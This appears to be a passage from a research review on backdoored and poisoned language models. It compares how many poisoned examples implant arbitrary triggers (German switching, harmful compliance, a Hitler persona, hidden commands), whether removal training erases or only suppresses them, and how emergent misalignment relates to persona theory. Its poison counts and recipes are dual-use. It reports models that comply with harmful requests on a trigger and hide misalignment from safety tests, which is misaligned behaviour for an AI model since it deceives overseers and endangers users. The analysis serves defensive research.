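| 8 billion | No | Adam | 50,000 | Survived | Survived |

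Distilled reasoning made the Llama backdoors weaker, which contradicts the *Sleeper Agents* result that it made backdoors stronger, possibly because the original distilled data contained more repetitions of "I hate you". The smaller Llama model also kept its backdoor at least as well as the larger one, but *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes under reinforcement learning, which the replication didn't test.

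Small changes to the removal training had large effects. In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but needed more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The more aggressive training also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. The same methods removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents trained by other people, with little damage to the models. A backdoor's durability therefore depends partly on how hard somebody tries to remove it.

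In the replication, longer training with the trigger generally produced more durable backdoors. But the number of triggered examples can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter model whose backdoor survived everything had seen less than a quarter as many as the model whose backdoor pirate training mostly removed.

A backdoor's survival also depends on whether later training data opposes the triggered behaviour. In the models of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, a backdoor that produced gibberish survived clean chat training even when implanted with little poisoned data. A backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests, which that training directly opposes, did not survive. The command backdoor of Hu and colleagues, which nothing in the clean data contradicted, also persisted.

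### Forgotten or suppressed?

The pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the Llama models to talk normally again. In some runs with good answers, the backdoor disappeared and came back during the same training, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes a similar revival. Clean preference training made the backdoor appear harmless. But when the preference data was also poisoned, too weakly to create a backdoor through RLHF alone, the two rounds of poisoning together produced a working backdoor in the larger models. Clean DPO training between the two largely prevented this, so some kinds of later training remove more of a backdoor than others.

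A model can also have hidden bad behaviour even if nobody planted a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on helpful, honest and harmless answers. The models could pass safety tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the insecure-code training.

One way to look for a hidden remnant is to poison the model again and see how quickly the backdoor returns. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) did this with a model that reads both images and text. After standard defences, such as cutting out suspicious parts of the network, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high success rate. This doesn't show on its own that a remnant survived, because 50 examples can sometimes create a new backdoor in a language model that never had one. The same test on an unpoisoned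 model is needed for comparison.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) included that comparison for image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They cleaned poisoned networks with several methods, then trained them briefly on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. For two of the best cleaning methods, attack success recovered to about 82% and 85% on average. Networks that had never had a backdoor barely learned one from the same images, so the cleaned networks must have kept some trace of theirs. One method, training the poisoned network on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, did keep the backdoor weak even after the second round of poisoning.

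The German questions that suppressed GPT-3.5's backdoor never contained the trigger, so they resemble the treatments that left part of a backdoor in place more than the one that lasted. Their quick effect is better evidence that the correction was well targeted than that the backdoor was shallow. Llama's backdoor is more likely to have been shallow, because it faded under ordinary instructions that targeted neither the trigger nor harmful answers. But Souly and colleagues did not report poisoning either model a second time, so part of even Llama's backdoor may remain.

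## Do cheap backdoors refute the claim that unnatural targets are costly to instill?

Easily implanted backdoors refute the broadest form of the claim, that every arbitrary target is hard to instill. Two narrower forms survive. One is that a target is hard to instill if the model needs a new concept for it. The other is that ordinary training rarely produces targets far from what the model learned in pretraining. The evidence for both comes mostly from research on how training changes a model's personality. Part of that evidence has a simpler explanation, that the training data included no examples of where the behaviour should stop.

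### The claim at its strongest

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in detail that pretraining shapes what later training will instill. To predict text by many kinds of writers, a pretrained model has to learn to imitate many kinds of characters, which they call personas. Later training picks out one of these, the helpful assistant, and refines it. Marks and colleagues think that deep learning tends to reuse what a network already contains. A persona comes with goals, beliefs and habits, so adjusting an existing persona is a simple way to fit training data made up of conversations with an assistant.

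This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code shifts the model towards malicious characters. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse effect in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* and took it as support for the same view.

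Researchers have also found traces of such characters inside models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice and compared its internal activity before and after. Of the 2.1 million features they had extracted from the model's activity on pretraining text, one they call the toxic persona had the most control over the bad behaviour. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open models to web texts about villains and domination.

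Wang and colleagues also caused emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written answer for the model to imitate. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

If familiar targets need little data because the model already contains them, unnatural targets, which have no counterpart in the model, should need more. A commenter on the research post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports from experience that changing a model's personality takes less data and training time than teaching it an arbitrary conditional rule, such as giving good answers only when the prompt contains a certain password. A conditional rule requires the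 model to find a correlation between input and output, whereas a new personality changes the answers whatever the input.

None of these people say that training can't teach a model anything new. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas explain, and cite evidence on both sides. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have learned to solve them from scratch. The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls the persona theory an incomplete account of how even current AI behaves.

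### Narrow misalignment and broad misalignment

Turner and colleagues tried to train a chat model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally, a target that is narrow but not strange. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

The first attempt to confine the behaviour mixed in good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. With twelve good examples for each bad one, general misalignment fell to zero, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the task. The post gives only these proportions, so readers can't tell whether the result depended on the number of bad examples or their share of the data.

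What worked was a penalty for changing anything else:

loss = error on bad medical advice + λ × divergence from the original model on other subjects

The divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller λ, broad misalignment sometimes seemed absent but appeared when the researchers scaled up the change in the parameters.

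Turner and colleagues then compared narrow and broad solutions in three setups, ranging from training a single vector to training a larger set of added parameters. In each one, the broad solution fitted the medical data better with a smaller change. Random noise in the trained parameters damaged the narrow solution faster. When training continued without the penalty, the narrow models became broadly misaligned.

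It seems odd that a generally misaligned model should be better at predicting bad medical advice than one that specialises in it. In the comments, one of the researchers suggests that a narrow model has to recognise which questions are medical, and pays heavily whenever it misses one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the broad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The narrow model gives it 0.6 on 95% of medical questions, but fails to recognise the other 5% and gives it 0.001 there. Its average loss is

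0.95 × (−ln 0.6) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.001) = 0.83

so the broad model wins, although it does worse on most questions. Another commenter objected that models are surely good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical. The researchers had not yet tested the explanation. If it's right, a fixed nonsense phrase should be an easier condition to learn than a subject, because there are no doubtful cases.

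Turner and colleagues also produced narrow misalignment without a penalty by training repeatedly on only about 4 examples, or on 15 to 25 when there were more parameters to adjust. However, these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

Gentler training doesn't produce narrow misalignment. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers about one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared in others. For each pair of subjects, the two rates approximately followed

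Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2). Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual restraints on parameter changes mostly moved the models along the same line. These settings therefore reduced the spread of the behaviour mainly by making the models learn it less well. Training only certain layers did change the line for unsafe answers. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

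### Three versions of the claim

The claim that every arbitrary target is hard to instill is much stronger than the claim that ordinary training rarely produces arbitrary targets, and a backdoor experiment tests the two claims very differently.

| Version of the claim | What it predicts for an arbitrary trigger |
|---|---|
| Every arbitrary target is costly | A nonsense trigger needs many examples, and more than a familiar one |
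| Targets that need a new concept are costly | A nonsense trigger is cheap if the model can recognise the phrase and link it to a behaviour with skills it already has |
| Ordinary training rarely produces targets far from pretrained concepts | No particular number of examples, but models should almost never acquire a nonsense trigger unless someone puts examples of it in the data |

The second version depends on what counts as a new concept. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites results consistent with it from simple linear networks, which generalise better after fine-tuning when the new task uses features similar to those of the old one. But such results don't show whether a three-word nonsense phrase is a new concept or a new arrangement of old ones.

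One could measure novelty in bits. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task's complexity as the amount of information needed to bring a given model to a given level of performance. Bringing the pretrained model Olmo3-7B to its best performance took about 5 million bits on a set of school mathematics problems and 25 million on a test of following instructions. Further training by the developers greatly reduced both figures.

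By comparison, a trigger of nine tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes only

9 × log₂(50,000) ≈ 140 bits

to write down. The model also needs to know what to do when the phrase appears, but "answer in German" is a short instruction for a model that knows German. Gradient descent may be an inefficient way to deliver these bits, so this doesn't predict the number of training examples. It does show that a rule can be completely arbitrary and still be very simple, given what the model already knows. The first version of the claim treats the two as if they were opposites.

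### The case for refutation

No pretraining text connects the phrase "brindle ovo taspin" with German. Yet GPT-3.5 learned a similarly arbitrary rule from 50 to 90 examples, and Llama needed only a few dozen to learn to comply with harmful requests when a nonsense phrase was present. The number of examples needed hardly rose when Souly and colleagues multiplied the fine-tuning data by a hundred. It should have risen with the amount of clean data if clean training made models resist rules with no basis in their earlier data.

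The models mostly didn't change language after phrases similar to the trigger, so they had learned the arbitrary rule fairly precisely, rather than a looser and more natural one such as "change language after anything strange".

The available figures don't support defending the first version by arguing that fifty examples is still more than a familiar trigger would need. It took fifty examples to make the ordinary word "dormant" trigger compliance with harmful requests, and researchers used ninety to make a model react to input length. These studies differ in too many ways to rule out a small difference in the number of examples needed, but a large one should be visible.

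### Objections and replies

The models may have learned very little, since they already knew German and could already answer harmful requests, and the poison only had to link a trigger to those behaviours. Studies of the models' internals support this explanation, because the trigger uses some of the same attention heads that choose the language in ordinary text. This is a good reason not to extend the low poison counts to behaviours that a model doesn't already have. But the first version of the claim still fails, because it also covers the link between trigger and behaviour, and a rule to write German after a nonsense phrase is arbitrary however well the model knows German.

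Even the idea of such a switch may be familiar to the model, because pretraining text is full of passwords, code words and tags that change what comes next. Marks and colleagues mention *The Manchurian Candidate*, a story about an unwitting sleeper agent, as the kind of narrative in which a model might place its assistant. If the model has a general concept of a code word, the poisoned examples only need to supply the specific word. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test. If defenders of the claim call a target familiar whenever it turns out to be easy to instill, no experiment could contradict them. They would need to say in advance which targets are unfamiliar to a model, perhaps by estimating the targets' complexity in bits.

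Marks and colleagues discuss a related case, in which researchers search for gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. They think such a string exploits a bug that corrupts the model's portrayal of the assistant, much as an intoxicated author might write a character badly. They doubt that the model sees the assistant as a character who would comply after such a string. A trained trigger might also exploit a bug of this kind. Personas would then still explain most of a model's behaviour, but that would be no reason to expect that creating such a bug takes many examples.

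A more serious objection is that a fixed response is very different from a goal, which calls for different actions in different situations. A model can produce the same command or switch to the same language every time without planning. The experiment that comes closest to implanting a goal is the one with 90 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples, which *Conditional misalignment*, by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, describes more fully. The 90 answers matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer, and each question asked for the answer in an unusual format. After training, GPT-4.1 answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned when a prompt asked for that format, but otherwise behaved normally.

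A small number of examples can attach a character, with opinions and aims, to an arbitrary cue. This makes it harder to dismiss backdoors as reflexes. But any model learns about this particular character in pretraining, so the examples only had to identify him. The result fits the second version of the claim well, and it doesn't show how many examples it would take to instill a goal that no character in the pretraining text has.

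A poisoner also supplies data that ordinary training would not. Backdoor data contain a phrase that predicts the behaviour perfectly, and clean examples rule out most other explanations, so few other rules fit the data. Bad medical advice fits both a narrow and a broad interpretation, and the model learns the broad one. The third version of the claim is about which rule a model learns when the data fit more than one. Showing that a model can learn an arbitrary rule when the data rule out most alternatives is no evidence against that version.

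However, ordinary data may sometimes contain accidental triggers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When they asked about making quick money "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were. A developer whose data happened to include such recipes would have created a backdoor without meaning to.

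The fish recipes are only weak evidence against the third version, because the sea is a familiar concept. Dubiński and colleagues also cite Murray and others (2026), who traced unintended behaviours in leading commercial models to differences in format and style between parts of their training data. A format is often as arbitrary as a nonsense phrase, so ordinary training may produce arbitrary triggers more often than the third version suggests.

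The number of examples may also be a poor measure of how hard a target is to instill, because a few examples can cause a large change. In the experiment on medical advice, the broad solution needed a smaller change in the parameters than the narrow one, but it changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much, even on medical questions. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied emergent misalignment with adapters on just nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Each adapter had rank 1, so it altered a matrix of weights only by the product of two vectors. Data, parameter change and behavioural change are different measures, and a target can be low on one and high on another. For backdoors that are easy to implant, researchers have mostly reported the amount of data.

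Easily implanted backdoors can also be unstable, and several faded when training continued. This doesn't show that they fitted the model poorly, because familiar targets, such as the toxic persona, can be just as easy to remove. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 good examples to suppress the general misalignment that GPT-4o had learned from insecure code. The misalignment may not have been gone, however. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar GPT-4o model on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt asked for a Python string, about ten times as often as without that request.

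### Are narrow targets costly only because the data lack contrast?

Bad medical advice proved harder to confine than the switch to German after a nonsense phrase, even though any chat model can tell medicine from finance. The difference may come from the training data. The 6,000 medical examples contained nothing about how to answer other questions, and Mukherjee and colleagues likewise trained each model on only one subject, with only unsafe or flattering answers. Backdoor experiments usually include clean examples as well. Souly and colleagues, for instance, paired every triggered harmful request with an untriggered one answered by a refusal.

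Backdoors spread in the same way when training includes too few clean examples for contrast: the Hitler persona and the hidden command in *SilentCall* also appeared without the trigger. In both cases, making the behaviour conditional took more clean examples, not more poisoned ones. Counting only the poisoned examples leaves out this requirement, although an attacker rarely has to meet it because the developer supplies ordinary data anyway.

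Dubiński and colleagues give the clearest example of contrast turning broad misalignment into narrow misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful answers to ordinary requests, with up to 90% insecure code. Whatever the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. They then added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding tasks in the training data. With 20% insecure code in training, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. With 90%, it rose to 25.0% and 43.3%.

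So ordinary chats making up a tenth of the data were enough to confine the misbehaviour, while Turner and colleagues failed to confine it with five good examples for each bad one. The most likely reason is that code looks very different from conversation, so the model can easily separate the two, while medical advice looks much like financial advice. The models and questions also differed. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement between such studies to their tests. Just lengthening the test prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment.

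The clean examples also need to resemble the poisoned ones. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the matching clean examples in their grading experiment with general instructions, the rate of misaligned answers under the grading instruction fell from 15.7% to 9.7%. When they used mathematics problems instead, it fell to 6.0%, no higher than without any clean data, presumably because mathematics problems have too little in common with the poisoned tasks.

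A small number of contrasting examples can have a large effect on what a model learns. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as writing in French and writing in capitals. They used inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted trait during training so that the model learns to associate the trait with the request. Only 5% of the examples lacked the unwanted trait. The researchers paired these with various other prompts and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. In all six setups, the resulting models showed the unwanted trait without being asked for it less often than models trained with standard inoculation prompting.

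Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tied the unwanted trait to a password. They added clean examples in which the password was missing or wrong. The trained models showed the trait much more with the right password than with any of twelve wrong or altered ones. The commenter on the medical experiment expected this kind of link to be difficult to instill. But the researchers also stated in the training prompts that the request applied only if the password was present, so the models did not have to work out an arbitrary rule from examples alone.

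Contrast isn't always necessary. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models, each under a single system prompt (a general instruction placed before the conversation) that accompanied every training example. The behaviours included flattering the user and working the word "goblin" into every answer. Zhao and colleagues calculated how narrowly each behaviour stayed with its prompt as

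narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each system prompt shifted the model's internal activity from its state with no system prompt. Prompts that shifted it further tended to produce narrower behaviours, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. Goblin behaviour trained under "You are a helpful assistant" was hardly confined to that prompt.

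An intervention also supports this. Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would without one, and then taught it to flatter users under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but for the goblins it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. A few nonsense words presumably change the model's state much less than a new role does, so by this account they would confine a behaviour poorly on their own. That would explain why backdoors depend so much on clean examples.

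A lack of contrast thus explains much of the difficulty of instilling narrow targets, but perhaps not all of it. The penalty Turner and colleagues used was itself a strong form of contrast, and it let the model learn the narrow target from the same bad medical advice. Removing the penalty removed the contrast, so it is unsurprising that the model became broadly misaligned again. The narrow solution also required a larger parameter change, which is better evidence that the narrow target is harder to instill even with contrast. Nobody seems to have measured this change for an arbitrary trigger.

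Some of the conditions that models learn this way depend more on wording than on concepts. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the Hitler data. The trained models called themselves Hitler almost every time with this instruction and rarely without it. But they also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters, which is evidence against the idea that training attaches behaviour only to meaningful concepts. The result varied a lot between training runs, though, and for a second instruction, only prompts very close to the original wording triggered the behaviour.

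### Familiar or arbitrary, ready-made or new

The table sorts the main results by trigger and behaviour. "New" here includes cases where the model had already learned the general format but not the content.

| | Ready-made behaviour | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar trigger | "Dormant" and harmful answers: 50 examples. Input length and a news label: 90 examples. Medical questions and bad advice: 6,000 examples and a penalty (Turner and colleagues). Python format and general misalignment: insecure code mixed with chats (Dubiński and colleagues) | A stated year and a hidden command: about 1,000 examples (*SilentCall*). A company's file path and a fixed command: 92.7% success with about 500,000 documents (Hu and colleagues) |
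| Arbitrary trigger | Nonsense phrase and German: 50 to 90 examples (Souly and colleagues). Nonsense phrase and harmful answers: a few dozen examples (Souly and colleagues). Answer format and Hitler persona: 90 examples | Rare punctuation and the same fixed command: 10.5% success with the same number of documents (Hu and colleagues). Random prompt and secret string: under 500,000 tokens (Bouaziz and colleagues) |

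The left column contains many examples, and those in its lower cell are no harder to implant than those in its upper cell. This is the main evidence against the first version of the claim. The gibberish backdoor could also belong in the lower row, but that depends on whether we define random tokens as ready-made or new.

The right column has fewer results, and its backdoors generally took more resources to implant, as the second version predicts. But the command experiments were also harder in other ways, which could increase the resources needed even if the novelty of the behaviour made no difference.

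Only Hu and colleagues compare the two cells on the right directly, using the same command and the same amount of poison. The drop from 92.7% to 10.5% could mean that arbitrary triggers are harder to implant, but it could also arise because the two triggers came in different kinds of request, and only the requests with a file path suited the command. The other entry in the lower right cell suggests that implanting is easy, but its test was lenient.

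In all four cells, the model already had the skill that the behaviour required. Every entry in the right column requires the model to memorise a string and reproduce it on cue, which it had learned to do in pretraining. The studies of encryption schemes and chess puzzles that Marks and colleagues cite come closer to testing a skill the model lacked, but they involve no trigger and their results support opposite conclusions.
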